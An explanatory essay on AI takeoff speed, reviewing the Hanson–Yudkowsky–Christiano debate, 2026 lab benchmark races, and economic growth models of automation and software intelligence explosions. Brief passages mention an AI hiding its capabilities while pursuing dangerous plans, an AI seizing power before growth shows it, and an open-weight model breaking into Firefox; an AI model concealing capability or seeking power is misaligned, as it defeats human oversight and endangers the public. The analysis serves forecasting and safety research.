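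Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about why humans have been more successful than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky attributes this to a better brain design, which would be one large insight. Hanson thinks language let humans accumulate many small insights and pass them on. Both accounts fit what we know, so the example gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

Hanson also doubts that a breakthrough in one industry could start a new growth era, because each industry, such as mining, communications or construction, is only a small part of a rich economy. Human labour earns about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap replacement for it would be broad enough to start one. This makes AI a good candidate for the next transition, but only if it works across most of the economy.

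### Christiano's doubling test

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Paul Christiano later took over Hanson's side of the argument. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. He puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Two hypothetical growth paths illustrate the test. Suppose world growth is 3% in the first year and the rate then doubles each year, to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48%, 96% and 192%. Output more than doubles over the four years from the second to the fifth, before it first doubles within a single year, so this counts as a slow takeoff. Now suppose growth stays at 3% for several years, then rises to 30% and then to 300%. Output more than doubles in the final year after growing by only about 42% over the previous four, so this counts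 as a fast takeoff. Even the slow path goes from normal growth to doubling every year in about six years.

Christiano's main reason is that a slightly worse version of any invention usually exists a little earlier and is already useful. An AI that is excellent at improving AI should come after one that is mediocre at it. People will put the mediocre one to work, and growth will rise before the excellent one arrives.

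The four-year doubling in Christiano's test would add about 120 trillion dollars to the world's annual output. A single AI company could hardly produce that much without involving a large part of the world's mines, power stations and factories, so a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would almost certainly be a broad one.

A fast takeoff could still be either local or global. Hanson himself thought that the world economy might be doubling every year within three years of the first clear break from the trend, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. This could easily fail Christiano's test, although Hanson expected most of the world to share in it. (*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Hanson as expecting change over decades or centuries, which does not fit these figures.)

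Yudkowsky objects to the prediction because regulators might delay useful AI for years, for example by keeping working self-driving cars off most roads, and because an AI with dangerous plans might hide how capable it was. In either case, output would hardly change until very late. He also doubts that there is always a useful earlier version. Nobody had a slightly worse atomic bomb before the first one, and aeroplanes built before the Wright brothers' could not fly. Christiano can answer that companies work hard to make AI useful, so they will make the easy improvements early. Evolution, by contrast, did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, which may be why a few changes to the brain later made such a difference.

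Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay against measuring takeoff by output, thinks the test measures the wrong thing. He cares about when people lose most of their ability to influence how AI turns out, which could happen before growth changes at all. Businesses may need years to adopt a new AI, but an AI or a government that wants power only has to overcome its opponents, which could take much less time.

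Kokotajlo's historical example is European expansion. By 1700, European powers ruled large parts of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World growth was still close to its old trend, and in Kokotajlo's reading it did not pick up strongly until around 1850. Someone tracking only output would have noticed this shift in power about 150 years late. The example also qualifies Hanson's story about Britain, because Western Europe had gained much of its power over outsiders before industry sped up its growth.

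Kokotajlo claims only that decisive events could come first, not that they must, and he warns against relying too heavily on one historical comparison. He reports that Christiano was still unconvinced after they discussed it. Christiano expects companies to develop and deploy AI products much faster than earlier technologies, which would leave time for growth to rise first. World output was still growing at about 3% in 2026, so the doubling test cannot yet show which of them is right.

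### How close the leading labs are

The premises about rival projects are easier to check. In late 2026 there are few leading labs, as in Yudkowsky's local scenario, but none keeps the lead for long.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's combined index of AI tests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The five-point gain equals about four months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. It was larger than expected from the earlier trend, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point. About a week later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which now sits together with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

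The testing company Artificial Analysis found even quicker changes at the top. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points, and Google had 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November, Anthropic was ahead again with Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra was second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google followed the next day with Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which came third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

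So far, these results count against the premise that being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. Google was eight points behind, but its next model caught up, much as China gained on richer countries. The labs are also close in programming, the skill an AI would probably need most to improve its own software. Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' test of coding agents, and both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 scored 58.

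The ranking of models also depends on who is judging. Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers, ranked three Google models first to third in the third week of November and Fable 5.2 seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The top model led Fable 5.2 by 24 rating points, so by the standard formula users would prefer it to Fable 5.2 only about 53% of the time. The best Chinese model was 22nd, and would still win about 44% of its comparisons with the leader. But these votes record which answers people like, and that is a poor guide to whether a model can do difficult research.

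*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering. A few months earlier, Lee found a similar split between OpenAI and Anthropic in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In Artificial Analysis' October results, six models, one of them Chinese, each led at least one of nine tests. A lab that had found a powerful general insight into thinking would probably lead on nearly everything, so these mixed results better fit Hanson's picture of many small improvements.

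The way AI developed also bears on this. In 2011 Yudkowsky expected the decisive step to be a first working prototype that could run on an ordinary 2-gigahertz processor. Hanson thought that future AI would owe most of its ability to vast amounts of knowledge and computing power, and only a little to clever design. Today's leading models learn from enormous collections of text and run in data centres that cost billions of dollars, so Hanson was closer on this point, though Yudkowsky's 2013 account did include a project that succeeds by spending an unprecedented amount on computing power. Hanson did worse on the route to human-level AI, because he guessed that scanning and copying human brains would get there first.

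None of this tests Yudkowsky's central premise, which is about what happens once an AI can keep improving itself without much human help. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. Labs may well stay close in capability while they all still depend on human researchers.

Yudkowsky's comparison with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, shows why the threshold matters. Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a control rod a few inches at a time. The number of neutrons rose after each pull and then levelled off, until a final twelve-inch pull set off a reaction that doubled every two minutes. An observer who knew only the earlier readings would have expected the number to level off again. As Yudkowsky says, AI need not behave like uranium, but the small gaps between labs in 2026 are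 similarly weak evidence about the gaps between them past such a threshold.

### What spreads from lab to lab

Knowledge spreads between AI companies. Almost all the leading language models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. This shared design weakens one premise of the local scenario, that AIs would be too different to use each other's improvements. However, labs now publish less about how they train their models, which fits the local scenario better.

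Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how long followers take to catch up. Once one of these models has a capability, that capability is available nearly everywhere. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model in October scored about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Artificial Analysis found a much wider gap, though part of it comes from a change in the tests. The best model it counts as open-weight trailed the leader by three points on the old version of its index and by 12 on the October 2026 version. That model's developer had not yet released the weights, and the best models people could download scored 32, which was 26 points below the leader and also below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Private questions and held-out answers now make up 60% of the index. Developers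 cannot train on these, so the older, more public tests may have made followers look closer than they were.

A six-month lag matters more the faster the leaders improve. By the formula above, the leader is about 41% more capable than the follower if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Yudkowsky's account of widening leads will look better if open-weight models stay six months behind while progress speeds up, and Hanson's will look better if the lag shrinks to a few weeks.

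Followers can also do a lot with a model that is some way behind the leader's. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Kokotajlo's concern about decisive events applies here too, because such an attack could do serious damage without first showing up in economic growth.

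The labs also take a middle course between selling a discovery and keeping it, by selling the use of their models to millions of customers while keeping the training methods to themselves. A hospital in Brazil or a law firm in Poland can benefit from the best AI without learning how to build it. The use of AI can therefore spread across most of the world economy while development stays with a few companies.

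### What the labs have not released

Public tests cover only the models testers can access, and some of the strongest models are available to few people or none. Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when Artificial Analysis ranked it first in October. The daily news digest *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model had, by the third day, proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008.

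This kind of secrecy is relevant to Yudkowsky's premise that a leading project would keep its progress to itself. It doesn't show that any lab is far ahead, because rivals may also be holding back equally strong models. Competition also gives companies a reason to release quickly. Google released four models in seven weeks, which would have been hard if it had held each one back for long.

Still, a lab could hide a gap larger than the ones outsiders can measure. At the recent pace of progress, a company that kept its best model private for six months would be about seven points ahead of its own public products on Epoch AI's index, whereas Fable 5.2 broke the record by five points. The gap would grow if the company used the hidden model to speed up its research.

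## How the share of work automated affects growth

An economy's growth rate is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. Suppose an AI sector makes up 1% of output and doubles every year while everything else grows at 2%. The sector adds one percentage point and the rest adds 1.98, so total growth rises from 2% to about 3%.

If prices don't change, the sector's share of output grows quickly. It passes 7% after three years and 22% after five, when the whole economy is growing at about 24% a year. After about seven years, the sector makes up half of output. By this arithmetic, a sector that starts at 1% of output could produce a takeoff within a decade even if no other industry changed.

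### Falling prices and Baumol's cost disease

The calculation is wrong if the sector's price falls as its output doubles each year. Statisticians weight each industry's growth by its share of spending, which depends on price as well as quantity. If the price halves each time output doubles, spending on the sector stays the same, and it keeps adding about one percentage point to growth each year instead of a growing amount. If the price falls by more than half, the sector's share of spending shrinks and so does its contribution.

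Computers have followed this pattern since 2000. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how industries that don't get more productive become more expensive relative to those that do. A half-hour string quartet still takes four players half an hour to perform, as it did two centuries ago. But the players' pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concert prices rise relative to those of factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As spending shifts towards the industries that are hardest to improve,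 they make up more of the economy and pull total growth down towards their own rate.

A product's share of spending can also rise before it falls. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell said that new products start with almost no share because they are very expensive. As they get cheaper, people buy so much more that total spending on them rises. Eventually people have nearly as much as they want, and further price cuts reduce the share, as with food. Most spending therefore goes to products in the middle of this progression. Trammell thinks this pattern could hold down measured growth for a while even after machines do all the work, because spending would keep moving to new products that are still hard to make.

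AI is probably still in the early part of the cycle, since spending on it is growing quickly. The 1% sector could therefore follow the constant-price calculation for some years and then fall behind it. The size of the gap would depend on how well AI can substitute for everything else people want.

### A model with many tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated production as a list of tasks, each of which either people or machines carry out. AI moves tasks from people to machines. For *N* equally important tasks, and leaving out a term for the general level of technology, output is

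$$Y = \left( \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} X_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} \right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here *Y* is output and *X<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of task *i* done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is above 1, plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is below 1, the scarcest tasks limit output however plentiful the others are.

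The formula is easiest to follow with σ = 0.5. Both exponents are then −1, and output becomes

$$Y = \frac{N}{\frac{1}{X_1} + \frac{1}{X_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{X_N}}$$

Suppose there are 100 tasks with one worker on each. Every fraction in the denominator is 1, so the sum is 100 and output is 1. If AI then does 50 of the tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost, their fractions shrink to zero and the sum falls to 50. Output only doubles, because workers still do the other 50 tasks at the old rate.

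That assumes the 50 displaced workers stay idle. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those has two workers, its fraction falls to one half, and the sum falls to 25, so output is four times as high as before automation. For any share *b* of tasks that AI makes free, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−*b*) if displaced workers stay idle and 1/(1−*b*)² if they move. With other values of σ, the exponents 1 and 2 become σ/(1−σ) and 1/(1−σ).

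| Share of tasks made free | σ = 0.5, workers stay put | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay put | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 1.23 times | 1.05 times | 1.16 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |

Automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the first. With σ = 0.5 and workers who move to the remaining tasks, automating the first 5% of tasks raises output by 11%, while going from 90% to 95% quadruples it. Real economies would fall between the two columns for each elasticity, since a translator can't become an electrician in a week but might in a few years.

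In the model with an elasticity of 0.5, the AI sector that began at 1% of output can raise total output by only about 1%, however many times it doubles, unless it starts doing work that other sectors do now.

These are one-off increases in output, so their effect on growth depends on how many years they take. If output rises a hundredfold over 50 years, it grows just under 10% a year. If the same rise takes about 17 and a half years, it grows 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu make this point in reply to economists who expect Baumol's cost disease to prevent explosive growth. Bottlenecks often still allow a large rise in output, and if automation is quick enough, growth is explosive during that rise.

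### Acemoglu's small estimate

For the near future, the row for 10% may be the most relevant. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Productivity growth here means the part of output growth that more workers and machines don't account for. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, it has averaged 1.2% a year in American business since 1950.

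Acemoglu's method multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. With round numbers, if AI cuts the cost of 5% of all work by 15%, productivity rises by 0.75%, or about 0.07 percentage points a year for ten years. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, attribute Acemoglu's low estimate to the assumption that firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks. The available evidence on savings comes mostly from tasks that are fairly easy for AI, and Acemoglu expects slower progress on harder ones.

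Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of these empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. The same multiplication gives about 1.4 points a year if AI cuts the cost of half of all work by 30%, which would raise productivity by 15% over the decade. Such an estimate is therefore only as accurate as its forecast of how much work firms will automate within the decade, and AI's abilities have changed a great deal since Acemoglu made his forecast in 2024.

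### What seventy years of automation suggest

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how fast machines have taken over tasks in the past. They used data on American business as a whole from 1950 to 2023, and on agriculture, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software for similar or shorter periods. Because official statistics don't record which tasks machines do, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each industry and estimate, decade by decade, how far firms had automated each one.

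By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, they took over 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. At a given task, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Apart from the gains from better education, Jones and Tonetti find that people hardly improved at all. For example, they write that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix today than in 1950.

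Productivity has grown mainly because firms keep handing tasks to machines, which then keep improving. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Machines would still have improved at the tasks they already did, but the tasks left to people would have limited growth.

The ChatGPT estimates are a weak point. If the true pace of automation were half ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' minimum lead over people would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times.

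They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Most studies of how easily machines replace workers give values from about 0.3 to 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be no higher, because part of the replacement those studies measure comes from moving tasks to machines. When σ is this low, even unlimited amounts of some kinds of work add little to output. Software makes up about 2% of American output, and making it free and unlimited would raise output by about 2% if σ were 0.5 and by less than 1% if it were 0.3. Doing the same for half of all paid work, which is about a third of output, would raise output by about 18% with σ at 0.3.

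The result for paid work is sensitive to the elasticity. With σ = 0.75, output would more than triple. The result also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human work and doubled the amount of it, the formula would give a gain of nearly 50% at σ = 0.3. A later essay by Charles Jones assumes that substitution is harder. According to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, AI replaces all cognitive labour in this scenario, which is half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19%. The formula gives the same figure with σ = 0.2.

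Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation raises output, which funds more research, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace across American business, growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a newer simulation, from slides for a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), growth in the fast case reaches 13%.

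The fast case starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the real rate, so the economy has not yet begun to follow it. The slow case is also less stable than it looks. Whether growth eventually settles or keeps accelerating depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which is roughly

$$\Phi \approx \frac{h + \dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g}$$

Here *h* is how fast people improve at a given task (0.5% a year), *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and *g* is the initial growth rate of output (3%). If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. At the historical *x* of 1.7%, Φ is 0.98, or 0.95 in Jones and Tonetti's fuller calculation. At the computer industry's 4%, Φ is about 2. By the rough formula, an *x* of 1.75% would be enough to raise Φ above 1.

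In the model, a small, lasting rise in the pace of automation would therefore make little difference for decades but completely change the distant future. Even at 0.95, growth eventually reaches 19% a year, but not within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

### When machines can do nearly everything

Erdil and Besiroglu begin with AI that can replace people in most or all tasks and ask what happens next. Besides the calculation about the cost of an AI worker, they give an argument from research. Once machines do all the work, output depends only on machines and ideas:

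$$Y = A K^{\beta}$$

*K* is the stock of machines and *A* the level of technology. If β is 1, twice as many machines produce twice as much. New ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so research has diminishing returns. Let *r* be the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research spending goes up by 1%. Growth accelerates if

$$r + \beta > 1$$

Published estimates of how much harder ideas are getting to find imply that growth speeds up for any β above 0.68. At that value, doubling the machines raises output by only 60%, but the extra output also funds research, which improves technology enough to offset the diminishing returns to machines.

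Jones and Tonetti's model behaves the same way once machines take over the last human task, so the two papers largely agree about the end point. They differ over how soon the economy could reach it, and over what happens if a few tasks are never automated. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth falls back to 0.5% a year in the very long run if people must always do 3% of tasks. At the historical pace, however, this future and the explosive one are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so it might not be possible to tell which is coming from growth figures over the next few decades.

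A takeoff doesn't require automating every task, though. With σ = 0.3 and workers who move to the remaining tasks, automating 90% of today's human work multiplies output by 27. If that took 12 years, growth would average over 30% a year, even if the last 10% were never automated. Automating that 90% would take about 135 years at the historical rate of 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, and nearly 60 years at the computer industry's rate of 4%.

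These figures overstate AI's effect in one respect, because the formula treats automated tasks as free. Machines that dig, build and carry cost money and energy, and someone has to produce them. But the figures also leave out the extra research that higher output would fund, which would raise growth further.

### Whether the past is a guide to AI

Charles Jones notes that American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Perhaps AI will only keep growth from slowing, as those inventions may have done. According to the abstract of Jones's essay, growth will speed up only if the economy automates the vast majority of its weak links, his term for the tasks that hold output back.

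Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti fit their model to more than 40 years of data, while the most important information about AI comes from the last three to five. Several numbers the model treats as fixed could change. For example, if AI helps scientists search earlier work and choose better experiments, research becomes more productive than the historical data imply. The model also spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, although companies have a strong incentive to direct research at their bottlenecks. It includes no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, so human labour remains a bottleneck by construction. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

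Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. It predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around 2030. After that, the bottlenecks would be things like energy instead of human labour, and the elasticity that Jones and Tonetti rely on would no longer matter much. Jones and Tonetti's industry data also end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

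This forecast depends almost entirely on when capable robots arrive. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for several decades yet, such as helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to do better than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. Fast progress in mathematics and programming makes that more plausible than it was, but it is weak evidence that AI will soon be able to run a kindergarten class. If energy replaces labour as the scarce input, growth would still depend on how quickly the economy could produce more energy.

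Bazzichi and colleagues describe a model by Davidson and colleagues (2026) that allows for bottlenecks and still produces a growth singularity if automation advances fast enough. To predict whether a singularity will occur, economists would therefore need to know how fast automation will advance as well as what the bottlenecks are. They can't work out that speed from historical data if AI changes the rate.

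Trammell objects to these models for a different reason, which is that work may not divide neatly into tasks. He gives the example of a researcher who has to write him an email and then discuss it with him on a video call. An AI could write the email faster, but the researcher would then have to study its wording before the call, so it is quicker to write the email herself. Automating only the email therefore saves no time, but automating the call as well replaces her completely.

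If much work is like this, automation will affect growth later and more suddenly than we would expect from a count of automated tasks. Surveys that find AI used in a fifth of the tasks in a typical job would then be poor evidence of how close a takeoff is. The eventual effect could also be larger, because one very large AI system could use what it learned from one job in thousands of others, while a researcher can do this only within a working life.

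### Work that growth could do without

In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) instead distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. Output can't keep growing unless there is more bottleneck work or it becomes enormously valuable. Restrepo suggests that this work may include producing energy, feeding and housing people, delivering goods and doing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay the same without holding back the rest of the economy. It might include crafts, literature, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics.

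Restrepo finds that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that much of today's work "may never be automated", because computers would be put to more valuable uses. The share of jobs that AI takes over could therefore stay well below 100% during a takeoff. A count of automated tasks would be misleading unless it gave more weight to the essential bottleneck tasks.

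After AI takes over the bottleneck work, output grows at the same rate as computing capacity. People still earn wages, but only as much as the computing power to do their work would cost, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Growth stays exponential and never becomes infinite, even when AI does the research.

These results assume that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computation, and that computing capacity grows without limit. Restrepo takes the growth of computing capacity as given, so the model can't predict how fast output will grow. The model also describes an economy with far more computing power than today's. By Restrepo's figures, all the world's computers perform about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 human brains at the low end of the range in the paper.

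In *Discussion*, a comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) relax the first assumption. AI might need to master only some kinds of work, if expanding those could keep output growing indefinitely. But scarce materials such as rare earths could limit growth even if AI replaced all labour. Thompson and colleagues also expect a slow transition, because having AI do a task often costs far more than paying a person. They cite a study of computer vision in which people remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

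They also cited ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI then scored 16%, as a sign that some abilities might need vastly more computing power. That evidence is weaker now that later models have scored far higher. The study of computer vision is harder to dismiss because it concerns cost rather than ability.

Physical work may be the most important exception to Restrepo's assumptions. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025), physical tasks need far more computation than cognitive ones, and some may be impossible to automate. In one example, computing capacity grows by about 22% a year, and AI can take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. Between those two points, output grows by about 10% a year, roughly half as fast as computing capacity. That is slower than in Restrepo's model but several times today's growth rate.

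Bara's result depends on how well cognitive work can make up for a shortage of physical work, and Bara sets the elasticity of substitution between them at exactly 1. If it were 0.5 and the amount of physical work stayed fixed, growth would fade away no matter how many chips the economy added. The scarce work might instead be checking what AI has done. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people's limited capacity to do this will become the main constraint.

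### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus asked whether the world was approaching an economic singularity, a point after which improvements in computing and AI would make economic growth keep accelerating. He proposed six tests and concluded that the singularity was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, or the Takeoff Tracker, updates three of these tests every month.

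| Nordhaus's test | Used in the Takeoff Tracker? | Reading in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | No, too hard to measure regularly | |
| Productivity growth is rising | Yes | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Rising |
| Capital is growing relative to output | No, a takeoff might lower the ratio | |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Yes | Rising or recovering |
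| Productivity growth missing from official statistics is rising | No, too little regular data | |

Unfortunately, the test of how easily capital replaces labour had to be dropped, even though almost everything in the task model depends on it. The tracker adds other measures, including output growth, interest rates and energy use, for a total of 12. In June 2026, two of them counted as strong evidence of a takeoff, three as mild evidence and seven as neutral. The Stanford team saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff".

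The two measures that show strong evidence, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, both continue old trends. The team compares recent figures with the range it would expect if each series had stopped trending in 2010, so a measure that has kept rising since before modern AI can count as strong evidence. Even without a takeoff, about one measure in five should reach the level for mild evidence by chance. Five of the 12 did, but three of those five concern software or computing equipment and partly overlap.

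The mild signs are that computing equipment's share of all business equipment has recovered to the levels of the early 2000s, software has grown relative to other research assets, and electricity generation is growing slightly faster. Output, labour productivity and total energy use are growing at close to their usual rates.

A rising capital share also doesn't mean that a takeoff has started, and a takeoff could happen while the share stays flat. In Jones and Tonetti's middle case, in which the last human tasks disappear only gradually, capital's share of income stays near 36% while growth accelerates for decades. If some tasks can never be automated, the share eventually falls to zero, because machines become so plentiful that they earn almost nothing.

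One of the tracker's new measures shows more directly whether machines can reproduce themselves. It is the share of each dollar people spend on a product that becomes income for owners of capital, added up across every stage of the supply chain. The rest goes to workers. At 100%, machines would be making the product, its parts and the machines that make them without human labour. For electronics, the industry that makes AI hardware, the share is flat or falling slightly.

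## Whether a small part of the economy could take off alone

Part of the economy could take off without the rest if it produced everything it needed to grow. Otherwise it would have to keep buying from slower industries, and eventually it could grow only as fast as they could supply it. The smallest candidate is AI research. A larger one also includes chip production, and one that added robots, mines, power stations and construction could in principle meet all its own needs.

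| | What feeds back | What it still has to buy | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | Better AI does more AI research | Electricity, spare parts, some data and human work | Harder ideas, too few chips for experiments |
| Software and chips | AI also designs better chips and helps to make more of them | Factories, machines, materials and power | Long building times, work that needs people |
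| Robots and all their inputs | Robots and factories build more robots and factories | Land and raw materials | Scarce resources, regulation, tasks robots can't do |

### AI research on a fixed stock of chips

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates as AI improves AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips. "Software" here includes training methods and data as well as code. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on this route because a lab can use a better model to develop the next one almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

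Chan and colleagues also estimate how large the automated workforce could be. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, in a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so they count that many as one researcher's day. The chips could then do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, while leading labs employ thousands. The estimate assumes an AI that matches expert researchers and costs about as much to run as today's models.

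Such a lab would need little from outside besides electricity, spare parts and perhaps training data. The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can instead practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. They can do less of this in biology, where someone has to run the experiments.

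The participating share could therefore be tiny. Ho and Whitfill (2025) warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that companies might focus on automating their own research instead of spreading AI through the economy, and that AI progress could speed up before most of the world knew about it.

Today's AI progress still depends heavily on the outside world, however. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms add a gain of roughly threefold a year, and improvements made after the main training run add another threefold by Anthropic's informal estimate. These gains multiply to about fortyfold a year, and the extra computation accounts for two fifths of that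 on a logarithmic scale. A lab that stopped adding chips would lose that part, so its automated researchers would have to make up for the loss before they could speed up overall progress.

### The condition r > 1

More researchers speed up progress, but each new idea is harder to find than the last. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a standard formula from growth economics:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\theta} E^{\lambda}$$

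*S* is the quality of AI software and *E* is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and θ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as good provides twice the effort, so *E* rises in proportion to *S*. The growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S* to the power λ − θ. It rises over time if λ is larger than θ, or in other words if

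$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\theta} > 1$$

*r* is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the effort makes software 2.8 times as good, which provides 2.8 times as many automated researchers. That is more than enough to double the effort again. If *r* is 0.8, software gets only 1.7 times as good, and progress slows down.

Small differences in *r* have large effects. In the table, θ is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about as long as software improvements have recently taken to halve the computation needed to train a model of a given ability.

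| *r* | Fifth doubling takes | Progress is ten times as fast after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.8 months | Never |
| 1 | 4.5 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 2.6 months | 2.6 years |
| 1.9 | 11 days | 9 months |

The last two rows use the lowest and highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI. Chan and colleagues average the three, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a θ of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

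An endless series of these doublings would take about 19 months in total, at which point the formula gives infinitely good software. Chan and colleagues agree that this is impossible, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and chips have a maximum speed. But their tenfold speed-up comes less than two months before that point, uncomfortably close to where the formula fails.

### Papers, staff and computing power

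Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* by comparing research effort with improvements in software. They measured effort by the number of papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language processing. Their central estimate is 1.89 for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71, so the data hardly narrow down *r* in that field.

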